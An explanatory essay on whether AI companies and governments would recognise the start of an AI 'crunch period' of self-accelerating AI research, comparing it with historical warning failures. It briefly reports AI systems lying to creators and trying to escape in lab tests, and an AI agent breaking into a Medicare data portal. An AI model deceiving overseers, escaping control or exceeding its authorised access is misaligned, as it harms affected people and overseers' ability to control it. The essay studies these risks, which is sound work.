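# Whether developers and governments would recognise the start of an AI crunch period

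## What is a crunch period, and who would have to notice it?

A crunch period, often called crunch time, is a stretch of months or a few years in which AI sharply accelerates AI research and people make the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of whole societies or humanity, such as from AI systems that escape human control or weapons that AI helps someone build. The concept comes from AI safety research. It rests on a forecast, which not everyone shares, that AI systems will come to do most of the work of designing, building, testing and improving AI systems, and that progress will then be much faster than when people did that work.

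The phrase also has looser meanings. Some writers have used it for the whole present century. *Slowing AI*, a short post on what extra time would be good for, applies it to the period just before developers deploy "critical models". Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, applied it to November 2026. Ajeya Cotra gave the fullest account in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast 80,000 Hours. She led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models.

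### Why the risk would gather there

AI research can be automated to different degrees. AI can write a researcher's code, then also run the experiments, then also choose which experiments to run. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Häggström describes it as AI building its successors without a detour through human brains. Whether this loop would keep speeding up progress is an open question, because better AI supplies more research labour but each further improvement takes more labour to find. If the labour grows faster than the difficulty, progress keeps speeding up with no new human staff; otherwise, the company gets a temporary boost. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examined this question for METR in July 2026. The loop covers only software, since people still run the chip factories, which Cotra expects AI to automate later.

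If the loop does feed itself, progress otherwise expected to take ten to thirty years might take a year or two, or six months, Cotra told 80,000 Hours. The AI systems at the start might not be very dangerous, but those at the end could be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human at almost everything, and people might be unable to control them.

AI labour also becomes most useful for protection during this period. Systems that can do AI research can probably do much alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend), and they may be able to find and patch weak points in critical software. According to Cotra, the safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely to some extent on using AI labour in this way. Each company therefore has to decide how much AI labour to put into protection and how much into the next, stronger model, while its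 competitors face the same choice. Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail at this decision. For example, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might put only 100 of them on safety. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add decisions that no company could settle alone, such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space, and argue that these would have to be made far faster than human institutions can deliberate.

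The argument depends on the crunch period lasting long enough for people to notice it in time. Cotra concedes that if an AI system went from a modest threshold to superintelligence within days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice before it was too late. AI might also become excellent at AI research while staying poor at everything else, in which case people could know that the crunch period had begun but have no useful AI labour to redirect.

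There may also be no crunch at all. Important decisions could be spread over decades, or come in several clumps. Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level systems soon but think they will change the physical world slowly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough that society needs a plan.

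### Three possible starts

Nobody can recognise the start of a crunch period without some idea of which event marks it. Three candidates recur: AI matching a good researcher on most tasks, doubling the pace of progress, or being able to replace a research staff.

Whether AI matches a human researcher is a question of ability, and the natural way to check is to give AI and people the same tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", as an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Both milestones are weak because they leave out some of the work. If AI does nine-tenths of a researcher's tasks and the last tenth is deciding what to try next, the whole project may still have to wait for a person.

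The pace of progress has doubled when model capabilities improve as much in one year as they used to in two. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its own acceleration threshold on this measure and had to apply it to itself in 2026. Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling what each researcher gets done, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. If a model's capability is the product of the computation used to train it and the efficiency of the software that uses that computation, the growth rates of the two add up. If software supplies half of the growth and the supply of chips keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software supplies two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for software having to improve anywhere from two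 to three times as fast.

Software improvements in turn need researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and computation stays fixed, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that keeping the overall pace doubled for some months would take a speedup of perhaps 10 times. By the same reasoning, researchers who get twice as much done would raise the overall pace by only 20 to 30%, so staff impressions may overstate the overall speedup.

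Replacing a research staff has the starkest test. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, imagines that the leading company dismisses its entire technical staff. If its progress slows by less than 25%, AI research is fully automated. The essay also marks three levels on the way up:

- **Adequacy:** AI left to itself makes some progress, however slow.
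- **Parity:** a company would lose more by giving up its AI than by giving up its people.
- **Supremacy:** people only get in the way, as they now do in chess.

The 25% test is a little above parity. In April 2026 Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't have been shocked if it had already arrived. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year of that.

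In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in effect put dates near all three candidates. Starting from METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026, they inferred that AI progress there was about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, which is short of a doubling. They thought that AI able to replace a company's researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In the median run of their model that fitted the 1.7 figure, AI had already equalled a median researcher's "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, by September 2026. That last date is inferred from a model, and taste is one skill among several. Still, on these forecasts, an official who treats the replacement of staff as the start would act months later than one who watches for the first sign of parity with a single researcher.

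AI research could speed up before or after AI matches human researchers. AI that takes over coding and running experiments could double the pace of research while its judgement is still worse than a good researcher's. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. AI could also match a researcher on most tasks while the pace hardly changes, because experiments have to wait for chips.

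The candidates also differ in how anyone could observe them. No company will dismiss its staff to test how well its AI systems would do without them. Cotra points out that adequacy would be hard to notice, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. A doubled pace does show up in the scores of successive models, but it takes months of scores to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a few good results that came by chance.

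### From training to release

Much of the evidence arises inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, at particular points in a model's life. Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and code. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, often by rewarding results that a computer can check. Code suits this well because a computer can check whether a program runs, which is one reason AI became good at programming early.

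Testing begins during training and continues afterwards. The developer measures general ability on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known scoring, and looks for dangerous skills such as hacking. Outside evaluators sometimes test the model too. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that month.

The developer then uses the model in its own work, which is called internal deployment. Staff may write code and run experiments with the model for weeks or months before customers get it, and the developer may never release it. When a developer does release a model, it usually publishes a report, called a system card or model card, with benchmark scores and safety findings.

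So the public learns what a model can do when the company sells it, though the model may have begun to speed up research well before that. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that companies should instead publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, because internal use alone could set off the acceleration. The gap between internal and released models depends partly on competition. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by several forecasters, the leading company is so far ahead that it keeps its best systems to itself and sells products only slightly better than its rivals'. Cotra thinks the leaders will probably be within about a month of each other when a crunch period begins, which would push them to release. She is much less sure about what happens after that.

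### Four steps, and the people on each

The start of a crunch period is legible if decision-makers have evidence of it, interpret that evidence correctly, and accept the conclusion widely and early enough to act. The recognition lag is the time from the start of the change until they accept that it is happening, and the response lag is the time from then until a measure takes effect. Together, the two lags must fit into the time the crunch period allows, which is about a year in Cotra's default picture.

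Researchers inside the company see the evidence first, when a week's task starts taking an afternoon. But each of them sees only part of the work, and a speedup that feels great to one researcher may, by the arithmetic above, be small for the company. Executives can combine evidence from across the company. Anthropic drew on internal tests of AI research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey for its February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of this was not public, though METR had seen some of it through other work with the company. Executives also hold the authority that matters soonest, over chips, internal use and release. A board can overrule them, but it depends heavily on the information they provide.

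Outside evaluators have the skill to interpret the evidence, but they see only as much of it as a company allows and may not be able to share what they see. METR published its assessment of Anthropic with many passages blacked out, and Cotra, a METR employee, wrote about it without having seen the full text.

Government agencies could have the power to demand evidence that evaluators can only request. Wiblin told Cotra on 80,000 Hours that the Australian Productivity Commission, a former employer, could require almost any document from any company in the country, though Wiblin never saw anyone use the power. Cotra doubted that an office of ten or even fifty people could interpret such evidence quickly, or be confident enough to raise an alarm and have others listen. Legislators are further from the evidence. They decide what companies must disclose, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE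 Act partly do, and they need something firmer than rumours from San Francisco parties to justify costly measures. The public mostly sees finished products. Cotra nevertheless thinks an alarm about an intelligence explosion would have to become a society-wide conversation, as the alarm about COVID did, because a small group of officials would not be enough.

Suppose a company called Larkfield finishes training a model in January, gives it to its researchers in February and plans to release it in the summer. By May the company's internal capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, is rising twice as fast as it did the year before. The two analysts who keep the index look for other causes, find that new chips explain little, and correctly tell the executives in a memo that AI is now speeding up the company's research. The executives reply that a new data centre opened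 in March, that three months is a short trend, and that an announcement would alarm investors over what may be noise. They ask for two more quarters of data. Outside evaluators have reported accurately on the model, but they tested it in January, before anyone had used it for research. In November the new data confirm the analysts' conclusion. The board votes to move half of Larkfield's AI labour to safety work and to tighten security around its models, but these changes will take until the following summer, when the model in the memo will be two generations old.

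## Would there be an alarm that everyone accepts, or would the change come to seem ordinary?

The Larkfield executives had good evidence in May and waited until November, though nobody had lied to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to warn about uncontrollable AI, argued in 2017 that such delays happen because people fear looking foolish if they react to danger. He said a fire alarm works by removing this fear, but that no event will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If he is right, anyone who waits for a sign everyone accepts will wait too long.

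### The smoke-filled room

The argument relies on a 1968 experiment in which psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three, and some sat with two actors told to stay calm. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, students who were alone noticed the smoke in about 5 seconds, and 75% of them reported it within four minutes. In the groups of three, the first person to notice took more than 20 seconds on average. Only 12% of these groups reported the smoke within four minutes, and only three of the eight ever did, even when it filled the room. Of the students who sat with the actors, 10% reported it. If the members of a group had each behaved as students did alone, 98% of groups would have reported the smoke within four minutes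 (1 − 0.25³).

Yudkowsky thinks each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same, so everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false, yet people who would sit through smoke will leave when an alarm rings. In his view, the alarm creates common knowledge, because everyone has heard it and knows that the others have too, so nobody has to feel embarrassed about walking out.

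Every sign of approaching AGI will be open to dispute. People close to a breakthrough often think it is far away, as Wilbur Wright did in 1901 when he put powered flight fifty years off. People outside the leading project know even less, because the date depends on whoever has the best ideas. Experts also tend to judge the difficulty of AI by how hard their own work is, and companies pay them to do whatever is still hard. Five years later a student may be able to do the same work in a week, but by then the expert is struggling with something else. AI therefore always feels difficult to experts, so they can't rely on that feeling fading as a sign that AGI is near.

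Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. Most of the panel had agreed that AGI was very far off. After a silence, they tentatively gave two answers. One was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best programs then scored 50 to 60%. Within months, researchers had reached about 70%.

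He suggested that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone else gives AGI the same odds as they do and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, other people's opinions were holding them back, and more evidence about when AGI will arrive would not have changed that.

Nine years later, his forecast that the signs would stay arguable has held up well. He imagined sceptics still objecting that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a sensible conversation. AI now does both, yet Erdil and Kokotajlo still gave very different odds of an intelligence explosion in the debate that Patel hosted. His expectation that experts would not see AGI coming has held up less well. He allowed that, very near the end, it might become acceptable to say that AGI was perhaps ten years away. But in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought that AI able to replace a company's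 researchers would likely arrive the following year. If they are right, some close observers will have seen it coming. If not, they will have expected it too soon, whereas Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was further away than it was.

### What gets people out of a building

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting at the research group AI Impacts, accepts in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that embarrassment holds people back but doubts that alarms remove it. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while the person surrounded by actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved quickly once a person in a vest did. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some diners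 had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. These are anecdotes, and the professor who ran the filmed smoke experiment never wrote it up, but they are some evidence against the theory that an alarm is enough to free people to act.

Grace thinks alarms mostly work for more mundane reasons. They wake people who are asleep, and they give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. In a school or dormitory, an authority has also decided beforehand that everyone must leave when the alarm sounds, and it could make that rule without looking frightened because it did so before there was any fire. Without an alarm, concern builds in steps, as one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look.

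According to Grace, larger dangers have followed the same pattern. A few researchers worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence in 1976 that certain chemicals were depleting it, and national bans followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a handful of scientists, and others opposed them to the end. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 may have been a partial alarm of this kind. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a page from a question-and-answer site, notes that the release raised public awareness of AI and that much more attention to AI safety followed.

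Later research also limits how widely the smoke-room result applies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the presence of others did not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and sometimes encouraged them. It also cites a study of security-camera footage from three countries, in which somebody stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* instead describes the discouraging effect as weaker, rather than absent, when people see danger. But a street fight is easy to recognise, and several people can break it up more safely than one. The first months of a crunch period would be more like the smoke, because people could honestly mistake the evidence for something else.

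Grace has the better account of how concern spreads, but the process she describes is slow. The international treaty on ozone came in 1987, eleven years after the Academy's report, whereas Cotra's default crunch period lasts about a year. Grace concedes that this process doesn't look obviously adequate for AI, and suspects that coordinated action will come too late. One of her remedies is to build an alarm in advance by choosing something measurable, agreeing on what each party will do when it reaches a certain level, and giving someone, like a fire warden, the authority to call a halt.

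Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about this, expects the world to have more time. He argues that slightly weaker systems will already have transformed a great deal before the AI that transforms everything arrives. In 2018 he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently takes more than twenty years to double, so a four-year doubling would be obvious. On this view, governments will have dealt with the profits, job losses and accidents of weaker AI before they face the strongest systems.

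However, his prediction is about the whole economy. AI research could speed up inside a few companies while national statistics hardly move. Gradual progress would give people more signs to notice, but also time to get used to each one.

### Would an accident move governments?

A warning shot is an accident or other event that frightens people while they can still do something about the larger danger. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that one would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people were not alarmed. Each sign came in its least worrying form, with the AI misbehaving only some of the time, in a contrived setting,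 and perhaps only playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to continue, because an AI partway to superintelligence does not do a proportionate share of the damage.

People may also ignore an alarm because they dismissed an earlier one. *The Lemoine Effect*, another part of the supplement, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think LaMDA probably wasn't conscious. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every concern first, too early, and others rightly dismiss it. When someone raises the same concern about a much stronger system, people remember it as silly.

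People might draw the wrong lesson even from a real disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, AI companies could reply that the world urgently needs stronger AI to defend itself against pandemics. They point out that experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the origin of COVID, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. A shock mostly helps people who already have a plan. The United States reacted forcefully to the attacks of September 11, but part of its reaction was to topple the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had wanted to do before the attacks.

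It also helps to be able to find out what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified its probable causes and changed the spacecraft. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI developers cannot explain a model's misbehaviour in such detail, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

The shrugs are weaker evidence than they seem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the systems in these early incidents posed no great threat, so the people who shrugged may have judged them correctly and could still react to something worse. A modest accident outside the laboratory has already prompted one government to respond. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules,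 as Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Officials can learn from such a breach that a company doesn't fully control its agents, but not whether AI is speeding up AI research. A serious accident could happen even if progress hasn't sped up, and the pace could double without any accident, so even a government that takes every incident seriously could miss the start of a crunch period.

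### Getting used to it

Ecologists speak of shifting baselines when people compare the present with a recent past that was itself unusual, so a long decline never looks large. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly this happens with the weather. They counted the tweets about weather among 2.18 billion posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and compared each county's temperature each week with its average for the same week in 1981–1990. Because some counties had warmed or cooled more than others since then, the researchers could check whether people remarked less on unusual temperatures after living with them for some years.

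People did remark less on unusual temperatures as they recurred. In cold conditions, a week 3°C below the old average drew extra comment at first, but no extra comment after about five years of such weeks. Hot and humid weather seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though the estimates were less precise. People treated the weather of two to eight years earlier as normal, giving the most weight to the past two to four years.

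However, they had not adapted. The mood of tweets that did not mention the weather still worsened in extreme temperatures after five to ten years of exposure. Moore and colleagues then projected this moving baseline through a century of high emissions. Temperatures stayed only slightly above what people would expect, and 26% of years were cooler than expected. Governments tend to act while the public is paying attention, so they may have only short periods to do so. Moore and colleagues add that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

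If they applied literally to AI, these figures would suggest that people would notice a crunch period. The whole period might last only a year or two, so someone who judged AI by the systems of two to eight years ago would find each new model astonishing. The change would seem ordinary only if people's sense of what is normal shifted within months.

The change may already seem ordinary to specialists. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treated it as news that GPT-5 had helped with a proof about quantum complexity classes, which are groups of problems sorted by how hard they are for quantum computers. In the post, which Willison (2025) quotes, he compared the experience to working with a graduate student and thought the model almost certainly couldn't write the whole paper. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, Aaronson mentioned an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu on quantum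 interactive proofs that would have been one of the top results of 2025. He had almost forgotten it within days of its coming out. One person's remark is weak evidence, and larger results came out in the same week, but unfamiliarity can't explain the lapse because the paper was in Aaronson's own field.

An acceleration in AI progress is also harder to notice than the progress itself. Someone who has been surprised by AI every few months for years cannot easily tell whether the surprises are now coming more often.

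Organisations can come to accept warning signs through careful procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. The design of its booster rockets assumed that hot gas would not damage the rubber seals. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and carried on. Each safe flight with damaged seals became a reason to accept the next. On Vaughan's account, the people involved followed their own rules and did not think they were gambling, because their standard of acceptable risk had shifted.

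The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose the company reviews a 20% rise in the pace of progress, judges it manageable, and uses the faster pace as the baseline for its next review. After four such reviews the pace would have doubled (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1), though each review would have considered only a 20% rise.

People who follow AI have a related habit, often called the AI effect, of no longer counting a task as a sign of real intelligence once a machine can do it. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists tasks including chess, Go, passing for human in conversation, making art and driving. Many people had proposed that success at one or another of these would mean AGI was imminent. Machines have now managed them all, but most people did not conclude that it was.

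Yudkowsky partly defends the habit of discounting solved benchmarks. The first impressive tasks AI masters are usually those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned a lot about chess but little about intelligence. He took AlphaGo's later success at Go more seriously because its methods were more general. Discounting one solved benchmark can therefore be reasonable, but it is much less reasonable when AI masters many unrelated tasks in the same year, because people are unlikely to have misjudged them all.

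The public alarm of 2026 is the best evidence so far against the normalisation thesis, because people who were getting used to AI should have been growing calmer. AP-NORC (2026) published its October poll of Americans under the title *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI, and Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in early December, according to Newsweek (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

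But a person can be alarmed about AI because of jobs, chatbots or data breaches and have no view on whether AI research has sped up. A better test would ask the public and officials every few months whether AI is improving faster than it was a year ago. If their answers tracked the capabilities indices through a real acceleration, the thesis would be wrong on the most important point. It would also be doubtful if the tenth incident like the Medicare breach drew as strong a response as the first.

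## How well have past decision-makers recognised a coming shock?

Historians can often date when evidence of a sudden danger arrived, when government leaders believed it and when their response took effect. Leaders did badly at Pearl Harbor, in the Yom Kippur War and in the first weeks of COVID-19. They did better with nuclear fission, the first Soviet atomic bomb and the hole in the ozone layer, though not always because they believed the evidence sooner.

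### Pearl Harbor

On 27 November 1941, ten days before Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, Washington sent the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, a "war warning". But no message he received from Washington named Pearl Harbor as a possible target (Cox, 2021, *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941*). American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages with many hints that it could be a target. Washington guarded these messages so closely that Kimmel never saw them, though senior officials assumed he did. The few people with access each sifted through hundreds of raw messages, and nobody wrote an overall assessment.

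Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, made the attack on Pearl Harbor the classic example of signals lost in noise. Signals are evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is everything that points elsewhere. In *Pearl Harbor*, she writes that several agencies held parts of the evidence, mixed with many other signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Prejudice made the noise more convincing. In *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an essay for the CIA, Northridge recalls a common belief that Japanese pilots saw too poorly to fly or bomb well.

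On the morning of 7 December 1941, American forces had one more chance to recognise that Pearl Harbor was about to be attacked. At 7:02, 53 minutes before the attack, two privates at a radar station saw the largest echo they had ever seen. They telephoned the air information centre, but the lieutenant on duty, who was there only for training, knew that some American bombers were due from about that direction, so he did nothing. He didn't mention that only about a dozen bombers were coming, and the privates didn't mention that the echo meant at least 50 aircraft. About 25 minutes before the echo appeared, a destroyer had fired on and sunk a small submarine at the harbour entrance, but the duty officer at fleet headquarters wanted confirmation before he raised an alarm. Frank (2021), in *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*, estimates that the ships needed at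 most about 20 minutes to get ready, so their crews could have been waiting at their guns. The army's fighters and anti-aircraft batteries probably could not have been ready.

### The Yom Kippur War

Israel had much better information in 1973. The Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, had a source close to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and this source had supplied the Egyptian war plan. But only military intelligence analysed such material, and its analysts relied on a theory that Israelis called "the concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and Scud missiles, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the failure, traces the Egyptian half of the theory to the same source. After April, the source reported that Sadat had changed his mind and would rely on anti-aircraft missiles instead. Soviet Scuds reached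 Egypt in August, but the analysts still kept the theory.

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join. Israel sent some reinforcements to the Syrian front. On 3 October the head of intelligence research told Meir that the risk of war was low and that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise. She thanked him for calming her down. Two days later Soviet aircraft began flying the families of diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria. By then most of the senior analysts who covered the two countries thought war likely or certain, but ministers didn't know this.

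At about 4:30 a.m. on 6 October the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, finally reported that war would begin at 6 p.m. The war, which killed 2,656 Israelis, began at about 2 p.m. Four-fifths of the army were reservists, and calling them up took at least two days. Meir ordered full mobilisation at 9:25 a.m., according to the Agranat Commission's partial report, *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974).

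The government's commission of inquiry blamed the analysts' rigid loyalty to their theory. It also found that the army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without the reserves, because military intelligence had promised to give enough warning. *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) found from declassified documents that Israel's leaders misunderstood whether a secret surveillance system was operating. This may have added to the false confidence, since leaders who thought the system was on would have taken a lack of warnings from it as good news.

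### The first weeks of COVID-19

The first public warning about COVID-19 came on 31 December 2019, when the health authorities in Wuhan, China, announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from the SARS virus in 2003, began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan the same day. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. The British government did not ask people to avoid non-essential contact until 16 March, and it ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

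Britain's public inquiry cited modelling in 2025 which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave of Covid-19. Infections were doubling every few days before the lockdown, so each week of delay did more harm than the one before. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) uses Britain's experience to argue against labelling a warning simply a success or a failure. For a warning to work, analysts have to understand the threat, the warning has to reach people who can act, and those people have to take it seriously. Britain's scientific advisers were meeting about the virus in January 2020, but ministers did not treat it as urgent for most of February.

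### Fission and the Soviet bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The physicist Leo Szilard had worried about a nuclear chain reaction for years, and he urged Enrico Fermi to keep new results secret. As Szilard later told it, Fermi called a bomb a remote possibility, meaning perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. President Roosevelt received a warning letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein in October 1939 and set up a committee, which gave $6,000 for experiments.

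Many physicists then assumed that a bomb would need tonnes of uranium, far too much for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough. Within weeks Britain set up the MAUD Committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, received the British papers and locked them in a safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this on a visit in August and took the case directly to other American scientists. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort on 9 October 1941.

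Szilard and Fermi could only compare hunches, but the later calculation by Frisch and Peierls changed the argument because other physicists could check it.

In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed two years earlier for a system to sample the air for radioactive debris. On 3 September a US weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected debris in which chemists identified fission products. An expert panel agreed on 19 September that there had been a test. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. President Truman told the public about the test on 23 September.

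### The ozone hole

British scientists had measured the ozone above Halley Bay in Antarctica since the 1950s. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone levels there had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. NASA scientists rechecked the data and confirmed the loss.

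In September 1987, before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It at first required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals under suspicion. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates had left the hole out of the formal talks because nobody could yet explain it. The hole had alarmed the public, but the treaty also drew on the older research and national bans that began in the 1970s.

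### What made the difference

The lags below start with evidence that decision-makers could have used, though historians could reasonably choose other dates.

| Case | Recognition lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | No recognition in the 53 minutes between the radar echo and the attack | Up to 20 minutes to ready the ships |
| Yom Kippur War | 10 days from King Hussein's warning | At least 2 days to call up the reserves, with 9½ hours left |
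| COVID-19 in Britain | 11 weeks from the Wuhan announcement | 1 week to a lockdown |
| Fission in the United States | 34 months from the discovery | 45 months to the first bomb test |
| Soviet bomb | 3½ weeks from the test | About 3 years to the first American hydrogen bomb test |
| Ozone hole | 28 months from publication to the treaty | 15 months until the treaty took force |

In both the ozone and Israeli cases, the time available mattered as much as how quickly decision-makers recognised the threat. Governments took far longer to agree on an ozone treaty than Israel took to see that war was coming, but they succeeded because ozone loss worsened over decades, so a late treaty could still prevent most of the harm.

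Dedicated sensors helped people recognise the Soviet bomb test and the ozone hole. The radar at Pearl Harbor also worked, but it didn't help because the report went to a trainee. The evidence of the Soviet test went to a panel that the president trusted, and chemists could agree on what the debris was. Israeli officers in 1973 could only argue about whether an army that had assembled for war intended to attack.

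It also mattered how difficult or disruptive a response would be. Replacing chlorofluorocarbons was feasible because chemical companies could develop substitutes. Ikani writes that Israel's leaders were reluctant to call up the reserves because doing so would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. But an easy response is not enough, since sounding the alarm at Pearl Harbor would have taken almost no effort and caused little disruption.

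### Were the warnings clear at the time?

The political scientist Richard Betts thinks most victims of surprise attacks had enough warning. In *Surprise Attack*, he blames the disbelief of political leaders rather than a failure of intelligence services to warn them. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he also doubts that reorganising the agencies would help much. For example, more competing opinions may leave a busy leader to choose between experts without knowing enough to judge them. Israel's experience supports this. The Agranat Commission recommended that the Mossad and the foreign ministry build up their own analysis to challenge military intelligence. Eight years later, Israel invaded Lebanon based on another shared theory, which overlooked the country's largest community, Shiite Muslims.

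Wohlstetter's work suggests a more forgiving view, in which signals stand out only once people know what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found evidence for this in 1975, when he gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who were told how an event ended judged that ending to have been more likely than others did. Northridge tells of a university professor who said in public on 5 December 1941 that Japan would probably raid Hawaii that weekend. On the same weekend, a panel of well-known experts agreed that the United States was unlikely to be drawn into a Pacific war. The professor's warning looks clear now, but an official had no obvious reason to prefer it at the time.

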